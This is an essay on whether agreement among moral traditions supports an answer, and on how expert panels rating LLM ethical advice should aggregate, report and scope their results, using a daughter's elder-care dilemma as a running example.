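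Moral philosophers usually test a theory against judgements about cases. In the method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium, a philosopher starts with judgements she is confident about, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises whichever seems weaker until the judgements and principles fit together.

A Kantian and a rule utilitarian will both tend to discard any version of their theory that lets a surgeon kill one person for his organs to save five patients. Their theories will then agree about this case, but only because both philosophers chose versions that forbid the killing.

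*Derivational Robustness and Independence* discusses the equivalent problem for scientific models. Suppose several models share core assumptions *C* but differ in their simplifications, and all of them yield result *R*. On the account the paper examines, this agreement increases confidence in the claim "if *C*, then *R*". It doesn't show that *C* is true. If *C* is a set of moral intuitions, agreement between the theories similarly shows that the verdict follows from those intuitions in several ways.

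Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that the intuitions are themselves evidence, and that adjusting moral theories to fit them is like adjusting thermometers to read 0°C in melting ice, which gives nobody a reason to distrust the thermometers. But engineers have independent evidence that melting ice is at 0°C, and nobody has such evidence for the intuition about the surgeon.

A better reply is that philosophers can only fit a theory to cases they have already thought about, so agreement about a new question, such as whether the daughter may leave a companion robot with her father overnight, is more like a successful prediction. Theorists also fit their views to different things. Confucian scholars work from the *Analects* and the *Mencius*, Catholic theologians work from scripture and Church teaching, and some utilitarians distrust intuitions so much that they accept unpopular conclusions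 about the surgeon. Agreement among these people is less likely to result from fitting theories to the same cases than agreement between a Kantian and a contractualist who were trained on the same thought experiments.

Philosophers can also manufacture agreement by "consequentialising" a duty-based theory, which means rewriting it as a theory about the best outcome. A Confucian may think the daughter must care for her father in person. A consequentialist can match that verdict by ranking every outcome in which she leaves him to carers below every outcome in which she doesn't.

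The ranking has to be relative to the daughter, giving special weight to her own father. If it treated all neglected fathers alike, she would have to abandon her own father whenever this would persuade two other daughters to stay with theirs. Few Confucians would accept that. But a ranking relative to the daughter is no longer the impartial ranking that classical utilitarians use, and its match with Confucian ethics is little evidence that the verdict is right, because the consequentialist copied the verdict from the Confucian.

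This objection doesn't defeat every argument for convergence. Parfit ranks outcomes by impartial reasons, without first consulting Kantian verdicts, so his theories could have turned out to disagree. The views of some traditions are also hard to rewrite this way. If a Confucian thinks a person can face a choice in which every option is wrong, no ranking of a few options will match her view, because at least one option always ranks best or ties for best.

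Panel organisers could ask the utilitarians to write down what they count as a good outcome before they see any answers. If a utilitarian later adds "being cared for by one's own daughter" to the list and then agrees with the Confucians, her agreement should count for little.

### Errors that traditions share

For much of history, a panel from several traditions might have approved of slavery. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Medieval Christian theologians and classical Muslim jurists mostly regulated slavery and did not call for its abolition. They reasoned from different texts and principles, so the agreement might have looked robust.

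One reply is that this panel would have left out enslaved people. The theologians and jurists mostly lived in societies whose wealthier members benefited from slavery, so those from different traditions had a common motive for the same mistake. Critics could also draw on the traditions themselves, as Quakers and other Christians later did when they used Christian premises against slavery. An expert who knew only her tradition's official teachings might therefore have missed what its principles implied.

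The example is a reason to lower confidence in convergence, particularly when the people a verdict burdens are missing from the panel. But convergence still deserves some weight, because most people also rely on widely shared judgements when they say slavery was wrong.

Organisers can also check the daughter's case for a shared error. Many societies have expected women, much more than men, to give up paid work to care for relatives. If panellists from every tradition told the daughter to go home, the organisers could give them the same case about a son. If they then told the son to keep his job, their agreement about the daughter would reflect a shared assumption about women.

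### Agreeing without agreeing why

These objections are weaker against the claim that an answer is publicly justifiable than against the claim that it is right. Public justification requires that people from each tradition have reasons they can sincerely accept, and it matters little whether they reached those reasons independently.

Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. He asked how a society could stay just and stable when its citizens hold conflicting religious and philosophical views, and answered that they could all support one conception of justice, each for reasons found in their own outlook. Benjamin explains that one person might support it on religious grounds and another because of Kant's or Mill's moral theory. An overlapping consensus is more stable than a truce because nobody is waiting until they are strong enough to break it.

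Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a society, so his argument doesn't automatically apply to advice for one family. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pays more attention to particular cases. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argues that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thinks this makes society more stable and lets people show respect for one another.

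Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* opens by quoting a similar thought from John Stuart Mill, that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends". For example, the Kantian, the utilitarian and the Confucian could all accept that the father shouldn't spend his days alone.

People can also agree on an abstract principle and disagree about cases. In an extract in Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Sunstein points out that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. If three panellists endorse "she owes her father care", the organisers shouldn't assume they would endorse the same arrangements for him.

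### The National Commission

The best-known example of agreement without shared reasons is the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Congress created the 11-member commission in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on its staff, recalled that the members usually agreed, even on detailed recommendations. But in a passage that Benjamin quotes, Toulmin concludes that "they could not agree why they agreed about it", since the Catholics explained the agreement by appealing to Catholic principles and the humanists by appealing to humanist ones.

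Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, later developed this into a view of moral knowledge. *The Abuse of Casuistry*, a review of their book of the same name, quotes them as saying that moral understanding lies mainly in clear examples of cruelty, kindness, fairness and so on, which even a small child recognises "at a glance". People settle harder cases by comparing them with the clear ones. According to Reichlin (2026), Jonsen likewise thought that the *Belmont Report*, the Commission's statement of ethical principles, drew its general ideas from conclusions that the members had already reached about particular kinds of research.

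If Jonsen and Toulmin are right, people know more about the cases than about the theories, so agreement on cases could be evidence of moral truth as well as a basis for policy. But their account leaves out some of what happened.

The members didn't always agree on cases. Tom Beauchamp, who wrote most of the *Belmont Report*, told a later US bioethics council that the Commission had been stuck for about a year on how much risk researchers could impose on children who would not benefit from the research (*Session 5*, 2006). He said the members finally allowed slightly more than minimal risk if the procedures resembled ones the children already knew and the research was likely to yield important knowledge about their condition.

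Two of the 11 members dissented because they objected to the reasoning. One wrote that only the principle of utility could justify the recommendation. The other, a lawyer named Robert Turtle, also thought the rationale was strictly utilitarian, and complained that the policy added to the burden on children who were already sick.

Beauchamp also remembers agreement on principles. In HHS's *Oral History of the Belmont Report and the National Commission*, a set of interviews by the US health department, he says the members had "complete agreement" on three words or phrases: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. They had much less idea what these meant. When Beauchamp asked the staff director, the director said he wasn't sure, and wasn't sure the Commission was either. In his own HHS interview, Toulmin thought the members had been too easily satisfied with the principles and hadn't examined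 how to balance them.

Some of the agreement may also have come from the way the Commission worked. Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, describes members who were deeply divided over abortion. They met for two days each month, usually with a dinner or other social occasion, and came to take one another's views seriously and look for common ground. This is a good way to write policy, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence that each member had separately recognised the same moral truth. A panel has the same problem if its organisers report only the ratings given after discussion.

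Pressure to agree can also leave a recommendation with little substance. Benjamin describes how the staff of a successor body, the President's Commission, wanted to describe access to health care as a right. Most commissioners did not, and they settled on a societal obligation to provide access. Ronald Bayer objected that this took away political language that underserved patients could use to press their claims. Baruch Brody thought the commissioners should instead have set out several theories of justice and asked the public to choose.

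### Safe for which case?

Agreement most directly supports the conclusion that an answer is safe. Suppose a daughter deciding whether to keep her job is 40% confident in utilitarianism, 35% in Kantian ethics and 15% in Confucian ethics, with 10% left for views she hasn't considered. If all three traditions really permit her to keep her job, the probability that keeping it is wrong is at most 10%, because it could be wrong only if none of the three is true.

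This holds even if the traditions borrowed from one another, as long as they cover most of the views she takes seriously. (Deciding what to do when they disagree is harder.) The calculation also assumes that the panellists applied their frames correctly and had the facts right. If the carers are secretly neglecting the father, all three permissions may be worthless.

Small changes to the facts can matter too. Toulmin told HHS that Aristotle had seen how a slight change in context can radically alter a moral judgement. Benjamin gives the example of a hospital ethics committee writing a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, whose religion forbids transfusions. Its members could not agree on whether pregnant Witnesses had the same right as other adult Witnesses to refuse lifesaving transfusions. Some thought they did, while some physicians saw the fetus as a second patient. After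 two years, the committee gave up on a policy for pregnant Witnesses and described the competing principles instead.

Agreement is especially fragile when it rests on different reasons. The panellists in the daughter's case might accept the LLM's reply for these:

| Panellist | Why she accepts the reply | A change that could reverse her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The carers look after the father better than his daughter could | The good carers leave and worse ones replace them |
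| Kantian | The daughter treats her father with respect and has broken no promise | She once promised never to leave him with strangers |
| Confucian | Her father wants her to keep working | He changes his mind and asks her to come home |

Any one of these changes could end the agreement. This may not matter to a court or a family with a single decision to make, and Sunstein regards such narrow agreement as useful. But an LLM may give the same advice to thousands of people whose fathers, carers and promises differ. Organisers who want to recommend an answer for general use should therefore have the panel rate several versions of the case, each with one fact changed. If the frames still lead to the same verdict, it is less likely to depend on a coincidence in the original story.

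### Norton's convergence hypothesis

Environmental philosophers have argued for decades about a convergence of this kind. Anthropocentrists think nature matters because of what it does for people, while nonanthropocentrists think species or ecosystems also matter in their own right. Bryan Norton holds that the dispute makes little difference to policy. In *Convergence and Contextualism* (1997), he says that anyone who takes the full range of present and future human values into account will choose policies that a consistent and reasonable nonanthropocentrist can accept.

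A short-sighted anthropocentrist might judge a plan to drain a wetland by comparing the value of the new farmland with the cost of the work. Norton's anthropocentrist would also count flood protection, fisheries, scientific knowledge, the pleasure of watching birds and the interests of people not yet born. Those considerations might be enough to save the wetland, which the nonanthropocentrist also wants. The encyclopedia entry *Environmental Ethics* calls this the "practical equivalence" of the two positions.

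Steverson (1995), in *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis*, replies that Norton's way of forming policy doesn't secure the convergence. Steverson argues this partly by describing a possible world where people have nearly complete biological knowledge and might know that a particular beetle would never be of any use to them. An anthropocentrist could then let the beetle die out, while someone who thinks every species has intrinsic value could not.

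Norton answers that the hypothesis is an empirical claim about real policies, so an imaginary world can't refute it. He also argues that saving species in all situations is very hard to defend, which suggests that a reasonable nonanthropocentrist wouldn't demand it.

His reply works if the aim is to choose a policy now, because both camps have reason to be cautious when nobody knows which species people will need. But it doesn't justify treating the agreement as evidence of moral truth. If the camps agree only because people know too little biology, their agreement could disappear as biologists learn more.

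Holmes Rolston III notes that Norton both predicts the convergence and promotes it. In *Converging versus reconstituting environmental ethics*, he objects that Norton's ever more enlightened human goals come to match what nonanthropocentrists want, and that Norton "can win only by moving the goal posts". This resembles the worry about consequentialising, since an anthropocentrist who can add new human interests whenever the camps disagree can always restore agreement. The word "reasonable" creates the same risk, because Norton could call any nonanthropocentrist who still disagrees unreasonable. To make the hypothesis testable, Norton would have to say in advance which human interests count and which nonanthropocentrists are reasonable.

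Westra (1997), in *Why Norton's Approach is Insufficient for Environmental Ethics*, argues that Norton's form of anthropocentrism already has no answer to some difficult cases. Katie McShane accepts for the sake of argument that anthropocentrists and non-anthropocentrists converge on policy, but thinks they would still feel differently about nature, because anthropocentrism leaves no proper place for love or awe. Norton replies that an anthropocentrist of his sort can feel both. He and McShane disagree about attitudes toward nature, which a count of shared policies would miss.

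### What realists, constructivists and relativists can conclude

How strongly agreement between traditions supports an answer also depends on what makes a moral answer right. Moral realists think that moral facts hold whatever anybody believes, so they can treat agreement between traditions like agreement between witnesses. It is good evidence if the truth explains it better than shared intuitions, shared interests or copying do. A realist can also say that every tradition on the panel is wrong. Parfit, a realist, hoped that progress towards agreement would make objective moral truth more credible. But a review of his book *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books describes the goal as still far off by either Kant's route or that of the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick.

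Constructivists hold that a right answer is one people would accept under suitable conditions, such as Scanlon's condition that nobody could reasonably reject the principles behind it. On this view, agreement is closer to what makes an answer right, but a real panel's agreement isn't enough, because its members may be badly informed, or none of them may have cared for a dying parent. A constructivist would therefore ask who took part, what they knew and whether they felt free to refuse. Benjamin, who is sympathetic to this approach, denies that agreement alone makes a position right, but thinks it can carry moral weight when a conscientious and well-constituted committee reaches it freely and with good information.

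A relativist thinks an answer can be right only by the standards of some tradition or society. If competent Kantians, utilitarians and Confucians all accept the reply to the daughter, it is right by three sets of standards, and their agreement is not evidence of any further fact. A Hindu family could not learn from it what their own tradition requires. The relativist doesn't need the traditions to be independent, and she can value their agreement because it helps people live together. Slavery is a difficulty for her, because if every tradition on a panel had truly permitted it, she could not say they were all mistaken unless the prohibition followed from standards they already held.

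## How should a panel's result be reported when the traditions diverge?

Suppose four utilitarians, four Kantians and four Confucians rate three outputs on the daughter's question. Output A tells her to keep her job and hire carers, because children owe their parents nothing special. Output B tells her to think about her responsibilities and do what feels right. Output C tells her to keep her job and hire carers, but to spend every evening with her father. The panellists score how acceptable each verdict is within their frame, from 1 to 7, and the organisers average the scores in each frame:

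| Output | Utilitarians | Kantians | Confucians | Mean | Lowest | Frames giving at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.50 | 3.5 | 0 of 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.50 | 2.5 | 2 of 3 |

A has the highest mean, B has the highest minimum, and A and C tie on the share of frames in which they score at least 4. The organisers can't name a winner without deciding how much one tradition's objection should count against the others' approval.

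### What each rule assumes

Under the mean, approval from two traditions can outweigh rejection by a third. Going from C to A lowers the Confucian score by 1.5 points but raises the utilitarian and Kantian scores by one point each, so the mean rises.

Organisers who dislike that trade can penalise inequality. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists several formulas for combining people's welfare, including

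score = mean − λ × variance.

The variance of the three frame scores is 3.56 for A and zero for B, so any λ above about 0.05 puts B ahead. A larger λ penalises inequality between frames more heavily, and the organisers cannot work out the right value from the ratings.

Ranking answers by their lowest score from any tradition lets the least satisfied experts determine each answer's rank. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) used a version of this rule with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They divided participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and scored each statement by the lowest rate of agreement in any group.

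In the example, this rule picks B, which doesn't score high under any frame. B avoids low scores because it says too little for anyone to reject, and a developer who trained an LLM to raise its lowest score might teach it to write more answers like B. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, warns that a vague statement such as "the wage should be fair" may get strong support despite its low quality.

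A statement with broad support can still be specific. At least 90% of each group in the peacebuilding project supported a joint demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. But the participants were all peacebuilders already, so a panel of rival traditions may find it harder to agree on a demand that specific.

The lowest score is also sensitive to noise. If every frame's true score for an output is 4 and each measured score has a standard error of 0.5, the lowest of three scores will average about 3.6 and the lowest of ten about 3.2. Konya and colleagues warn that with many groups, one low estimate, possibly mistaken, can exclude a statement that bridges an important divide.

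Counting the frames that give a score of at least 4 treats the Confucians' 1 for A and their 2.5 for C as the same failure. The count also depends heavily on the threshold. B satisfies no frames now, but would satisfy all three if the organisers lowered the threshold to 3.5.

### The Overton pluralism benchmark

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of threshold to members of the public. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as reasonable. The team recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each person three of 60 questions. Fifteen were political, and 45 were about broader values, including whether children should look after their parents in old age.

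Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight LLMs represented their perspective. The team then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4:

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints on the question

An LLM's score is its average coverage over the 60 questions. After adjusting for differences between questions, the paper reports scores from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. Even if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight LLMs covered it, the score is only 0.69.

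An answer that described every view fairly but left every group at 3.9 would score zero, so these figures don't mean that the LLMs left out most of the views. On gun control, seven of the eight LLMs scored zero. The other, o4-mini, covered two of six viewpoints, for a score of 0.33. A second version of the measure weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, and o4-mini scores 0.66 on that version because one of the two viewpoints it covered was the majority view.

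Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried thresholds from 3.6 to 4 and call the rankings robust because the top three LLMs stayed the same. But the typical rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's tau) was 0.64, which means about five of the 28 pairs of LLMs switched order.

Some of the groups were also tiny. About 60 people answered each question, and the team found as many as 19 viewpoints among them. On diversity programmes, one of the four viewpoints belonged to 1.7% of participants, or about one person. The unweighted score gives that person's reaction as much influence as the reactions of dozens of others.

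Unlike a multi-tradition panel, the benchmark used raters from the general public and grouped them by how they voted, not by named tradition. A Kantian and a Catholic who agreed about the death penalty for different reasons could be in the same group. The scores therefore measure how well people felt an answer represented them, but not whether it stated anyone's moral tradition correctly.

In an automated version, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts a participant's rating from her written view and her ratings of other answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested it on the 15 political questions and report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. They got that figure by replacing the human ratings of one LLM at a time with predicted ones and keeping the human ratings of the other seven. The rank correlation between all eight predicted scores in the paper and the eight human scores is only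 0.26.

Much of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was seventh in the human ranking and first in Gemini's. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. The automated version may help place one new LLM among several that people have already rated, but these results don't support using it for the whole ranking.

### Is a point worth the same in every frame?

The mean is meaningful only if a point represents the same moral difference to a Confucian as to a utilitarian, and the rating form doesn't establish this. A Confucian may use 1 for a grave wrong, while a utilitarian uses it for a slightly wasteful choice. If one Confucian point equals more than 1.2 utilitarian or Kantian points, B ranks above A.

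The same problem affects maximising expected choice-worthiness, the rule that weights each theory's assessment by a person's credence in it. Tarsney argues that precise comparisons are often possible within classes of theories that share strong enough principles. Act and rule utilitarians, for example, could both measure outcomes in units of welfare, but that doesn't give a utilitarian and a Confucian a common unit.

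One response is to rescale the scores so that each frame's scores have the same variance. In the example, this increases A's lead and moves B from joint second to last, because the Confucians' scores vary most and therefore shrink relative to the others. Rescaling could also hide the moral objection behind a low score, as subtracting each panellist's average could. Gustafsson adds in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that rules which avoid comparing theories, including this one, can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the person finds credible.

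Rankings avoid the need for a common scale, but organisers still have to choose a goal. *Optimal Voting* (2026) links the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, to maximising average welfare, and links the veto rule to protecting whoever is worst off.

A weighted mean also tends to pass over compromises. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, show that maximising expected choice-worthiness tends to recommend options that one theory rates very highly and another rates as barely acceptable. Output C, for example, cannot win under any set of weights, because it beats A only if the Confucians have more than 40% of the weight and beats B only if they have less than a third.

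Newberry and Ord prefer a moral parliament, an idea that Bostrom (2009) described as a kind of metaphor. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with minorities. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

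If each frame in the example had a third of the delegates and nobody negotiated, the utilitarians and Kantians would vote for A and the Confucians for B. The first two groups would expect an average of 4.5 from the resulting lottery, so they would reject C, which gives them only 4. The Confucians would expect about 1.8. All three groups would do better with a new output that scored 4.6, 4.6 and 3, if someone could write one.

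| What the method needs beyond ratings | Maximising expected choice-worthiness | Moral parliament |
|---|---|---|
| A weight for each frame | Yes | Yes, as a number of delegates |
| A common scale between frames | Yes | No |
| Rules for bargaining and voting | No | Yes |
| Knowledge of what each frame would trade | No | Yes |

Organisers could learn about possible trades by finding out what change to an output would raise its score under each frame by two points. But they would still have to choose the voting rule, and a parliament that decides by majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

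Organisers should keep each frame's weight constant across questions. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that when credences depend on context, maximising expected choice-worthiness may violate weak Pareto, roughly the condition that an option everyone prefers should win. A panel could have a similar problem. Suppose utilitarians give one LLM a 7 on budget questions and a 1 on family questions, Confucians do the reverse, and both give a second LLM a 5 on everything. Averaged over the two topics, both frames prefer the second LLM by 5 to 4. But if the utilitarians get 90% of the weight on budget questions and the Confucians get 90% on family questions, the first LLM wins by 6.4 to 5.

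### When to publish an average

Averages still have advantages. A developer who has to pick one of ten versions of an LLM needs more than a table of frame scores for several hundred outputs. An average also cancels much of the noise in individual ratings. If the noise in one panellist's rating has a variance of 0.50, the standard error is 0.35 for the average of four panellists and 0.20 for the average of all twelve.

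But averaging doesn't remove a real divergence. Recruiting more Confucians would give the organisers a more precise estimate of the Confucian score for A, but it wouldn't move that score closer to 5.

If a report gives only the mean scores for single outputs, readers may see a small, unreliable difference and miss a much larger one in a single tradition's scores. A's mean is 0.17 points higher than B's, which could easily be noise because the standard error of that gap is 0.29. The Confucians' scores for A and B differ by 2.5 points, or five standard errors, which is almost certainly not noise.

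The case for averaging is strongest for items on which the frames should agree, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Organisers can also reasonably average verdict scores over hundreds of questions to compare two LLMs, as long as they publish each frame's average too. They shouldn't use the mean to declare one answer to the daughter the best.

### Profiles, vetoes and bridging scores

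A profile gives every frame's score and shows how far its panellists agreed. For a single output, the simplest way to show agreement is to print the individual ratings:

| Output | Utilitarians | Kantians | Confucians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (4, 5, 5, 6) | 5 (5, 5, 5, 5) | 1 (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| B | 3.5 (3, 3, 4, 4) | 3.5 (2, 3, 4, 5) | 3.5 (3, 3, 4, 4) |
| C | 4 (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 (3, 4, 4, 5) | 2.5 (1, 1, 1, 7) |

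The Confucians all object to A, but they disagree about C, which one of them thinks is excellent, so the organisers shouldn't report 2.5 as the Confucian view of C. For a large set of outputs, they can report each frame's alpha beside its average instead.

A profile doesn't provide a single answer, which will frustrate anyone who needs one. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes a project by Chatham House and vTaiwan that accepted this limitation. The team worried that stressing consensus would hide the variety of opinions, so it grouped related statements by theme and displayed them in a diagram. vTaiwan's representatives said they use such statements as a starting point for in-person negotiations.

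Organisers who do have to choose can add a veto for severe objections. Konya and colleagues asked each side for its "red lines", acts it would not commit itself or accept from the other side. Before seeing any outputs, the four panellists in each frame could similarly write down what would make an answer unacceptable. They could then veto an output if at least three of them gave it a 1 and identified a sentence that crossed one of their red lines.

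The majority could not outvote such a veto, although it can outvote an objection under the RAND/UCLA definition of disagreement. If the Confucians vetoed A, C would have the largest share of frames rating it at least 4, and B and C would tie on mean rating.

With ten frames, however, some frame might veto every useful answer. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, study a milder rule, the proportional veto core, in which a group's power to block grows with its size. A group can block an option if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set is large enough:

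preferred share of the alternatives > 1 − the group's share of the voters

The Confucians make up a third of the panel, so to block A they would have to prefer more than two thirds of the outputs to it. They can't, because they prefer only B and C, which are exactly two thirds. The utilitarians and Kantians together make up two thirds of the panel, so they can block an output if they all prefer more than one third of the outputs to it. If each of them ranks the outputs as her frame's averages do, they all prefer A and C to B and can block B. This rule removes B, the bland answer, and needs no common scale, but it doesn't remove A.

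With ten outputs, the Confucians could block A if they all preferred the same seven to it. Their power to block therefore depends partly on which outputs the organisers collect. If most outputs resemble A, the Confucians won't find seven they all prefer to it.

Bridging scores reward approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add context to one another's posts. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) gives its formula:

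predicted rating = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* × *fₙ*

Here *μ* is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, *iᵤ* is one rater's leniency, and *fᵤ* × *fₙ* measures how well that rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, *iₙ*, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), X shows a note publicly if *iₙ* is at least 0.4.

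On a panel where utilitarians and Kantians usually agree with each other but not with Confucians, the formula would attribute much of A's approval from utilitarians and Kantians to their shared viewpoint. It would give more weight to the same approval from Kantians and Confucians.

The organisers of a small panel would struggle to fit this model, because they need many ratings to learn who usually disagrees with whom. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X places viewpoints along a single line to avoid overfitting. Three moral traditions may not fit on one line. Kantians might side with Confucians about promises and with utilitarians about family duties.

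Organisers also shouldn't copy the system's penalties. When a note scores below −0.05, X may count it against the raters who called it helpful. On a panel, that would discourage a Confucian from approving an answer she expected the others to reject.

### Why did the frames diverge?

A profile shows that the Confucians rejected A, but not why. The organisers can look for the cause in the panellists' written reasons, then test it with a follow-up question:

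| Source of the divergence | What a Confucian might write about A | Follow-up question | Can discussion remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual dispute | "Hired carers will neglect him." | "What if the carers were excellent?" | Often, if there is good evidence |
| Different reading | "It tells her to abandon him." | "What if she visited every day?" | Usually |
| Different weighting | "Her career matters, but much less than his care." | "What if her income supported the whole family?" | Sometimes, in part |
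| Rejected premise | "It is false that children owe their parents nothing special." | "Would you accept the verdict without that sentence?" | Rarely |

Different readings of the same text may be common. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed and classified their disagreements. At first they gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the variable. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where different answers were correct at the same time, agreement was at least 72% on every variable. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations that the annotators recognised as valid.

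The peacebuilding project had a misunderstanding of this kind. Israeli Jewish participants had named justifying the attack of 7 October 2023 as a red line. In a review by Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders, concern arose that the red line would also stop people from explaining why the attack happened. The group then agreed that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, while "explanation" meant a neutral account of its causes.

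The remedy should match the cause. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, distinguish ambiguity, where a rater is unsure how to judge an item, from disagreement between raters who may each be certain. They tested two remedies on people who rated how similar two words were or how toxic a comment was:

| Remedy | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Added context: fall in ambiguity, most ambiguous 10% of items | 21.4% | 25.7% |
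| Guidelines from deliberation: fall in disagreement, most disputed 10% of items | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Added context for every item: rise in disagreement | 2.06% | 3.54% |

Deliberation reduced disagreement only half as much for toxicity, the task that depends more on people's values. When Chen and Zhang added context to every case, disagreement rose slightly, perhaps because some people had agreed only while the case was vague. The same could happen on a panel. If the organisers specify that the carers are excellent, a Confucian and a utilitarian who had both worried about neglect may find they disagree about what the daughter owes.

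Organisers shouldn't expect better factual information to settle most of the disputes. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth (2019) criticises the popular view that many false moral beliefs result from ignorance of non-moral facts.

Weighting is the hardest category to judge. Discussion can change a panellist's weights by drawing her attention to something she had overlooked, such as the relatives who depend on the daughter's salary. But Sutrop, a philosopher, lists incommensurable fundamental values among the possible sources of moral disagreement. A Confucian who thinks no salary can be weighed against a father's care is rejecting the comparison, not giving the salary a low weight, so her objection belongs with the rejected premises.

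At least two readers from different traditions should classify the reasons independently, because a utilitarian might mistake a rejected premise for a factual error. The organisers can also test a classification by editing the answer. If they delete the sentence saying that children owe their parents nothing special, and other Confucians give the new version a 4, the Confucians were probably objecting mainly to that premise. If the score stays at 1, they object to the verdict itself.

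## What can be claimed when no such panel can be assembled?

Experts turn down invitations, drop out, or cost more than the budget allows. If every Confucian declines, the organisers can still publish what the Kantians and utilitarians thought of an answer, but they can't claim to have judgments from all the traditions they planned to include. Contingency scoping means deciding in advance how to narrow an evaluation's claims if part or all of the panel is missing.

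The organisers should decide how to describe the panel before anyone sees a rating, because afterwards they can pick whichever description suits the result. Suppose seven in ten Confucian scholars would reject an answer, but only one joins the panel. The organisers may report that the traditions agree if she accepts the answer, but call her a lone dissenter if she rejects it. If many teams did this, about 30% would report that Confucians accept the answer, and none would report that most Confucians reject it.

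A one-page contingency plan can list each claim the organisers hope to make, the smallest panel that would support it, and the weaker claim they will make if they fall short. It can also set a closing date for recruitment, so that they don't keep recruiting experts from a tradition until one gives a convenient score.

The plan also needs a rule for people who leave halfway through. If a Catholic panellist leaves because of illness, her departure isn't evidence about the outputs, but if she leaves because she thinks an LLM should never advise a daughter on such a question, the remaining scores omit a moral objection. The organisers should ask people why they left and, with their permission, publish the reasons.

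### Five shortfalls

| What is missing | Strongest claim left | Claim to give up |
|---|---|---|
| One tradition | "The Kantians, utilitarians and Catholics on this panel accepted the verdict." | "All the major traditions accept the verdict." |
| All but one panellist in each tradition | "These experts differed." | "These traditions differ." |
| Every tradition but one | "Three Confucian scholars agreed that the output misdescribes *xiao*." | Any comparison between traditions |
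| Experts, leaving only lay adherents | "Most of these 40 Catholics found the advice acceptable." | "The output states Catholic teaching correctly." |
| All human raters | "The output contradicts itself." | Any claim about how people in a tradition would judge it |

Leaving a tradition off the panel weakens claims of agreement more than claims of disagreement. If Kantians and utilitarians disagree about an answer, their disagreement stands whatever Confucians would have said. But "no tradition objected" may be true only because the tradition that would have objected is absent. In the earlier example of three outputs, output A had the lowest minimum score because the Confucians gave it a 1. Without them, its minimum would be 5, the highest of the three.

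A lone Confucian can't represent her whole tradition, but she can correct errors that other people can verify. If an output misattributes a sentence to Mencius, readers can check her correction against the text. She can also describe how other Confucians might rate the output, but the organisers should present this as her opinion, not a measurement.

A panel from a single tradition can measure agreement within that tradition and judge how accurately an AI answer represents it. The panel's scores for reasoning quality need a label such as "as judged by Confucian scholars", because they may partly reflect what scholars in that tradition in particular look for.

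Lay adherents may know better than a theologian whether advice fits the way they live, but they may not know what their tradition officially teaches. Unless the organisers drew a representative sample, they can also make claims only about the people they asked. The answers of forty Catholics from one parish in Manila, for example, don't show what Catholics in general think.

### What evaluators can test without a panel

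Evaluators can still check the parts of an answer that don't depend on a moral tradition, such as what carers cost, whether the law requires children to support their parents, and whether a quotation from the *Analects* is genuine.

They can also check whether a conclusion follows from its stated premises, though a test of this may measure something else. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ran follow-up experiments to test whether their first evaluation was measuring reasoning or format. They varied the output format and the framing of the question, and examined whether the source excerpt mattered.

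Logic software can help choose questions. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) used an LLM to extract dilemmas from classic novels and translate each into logical statements. A solver checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. In the daughter's case, the duties "work in another city all day" and "care for your father in person all day" would pass. "Keep your job" and "make sure somebody competent looks after him" would fail, because she can do both. The solver can't check whether the translation is faithful to the story, or whether any two traditions disagree about the dilemma.

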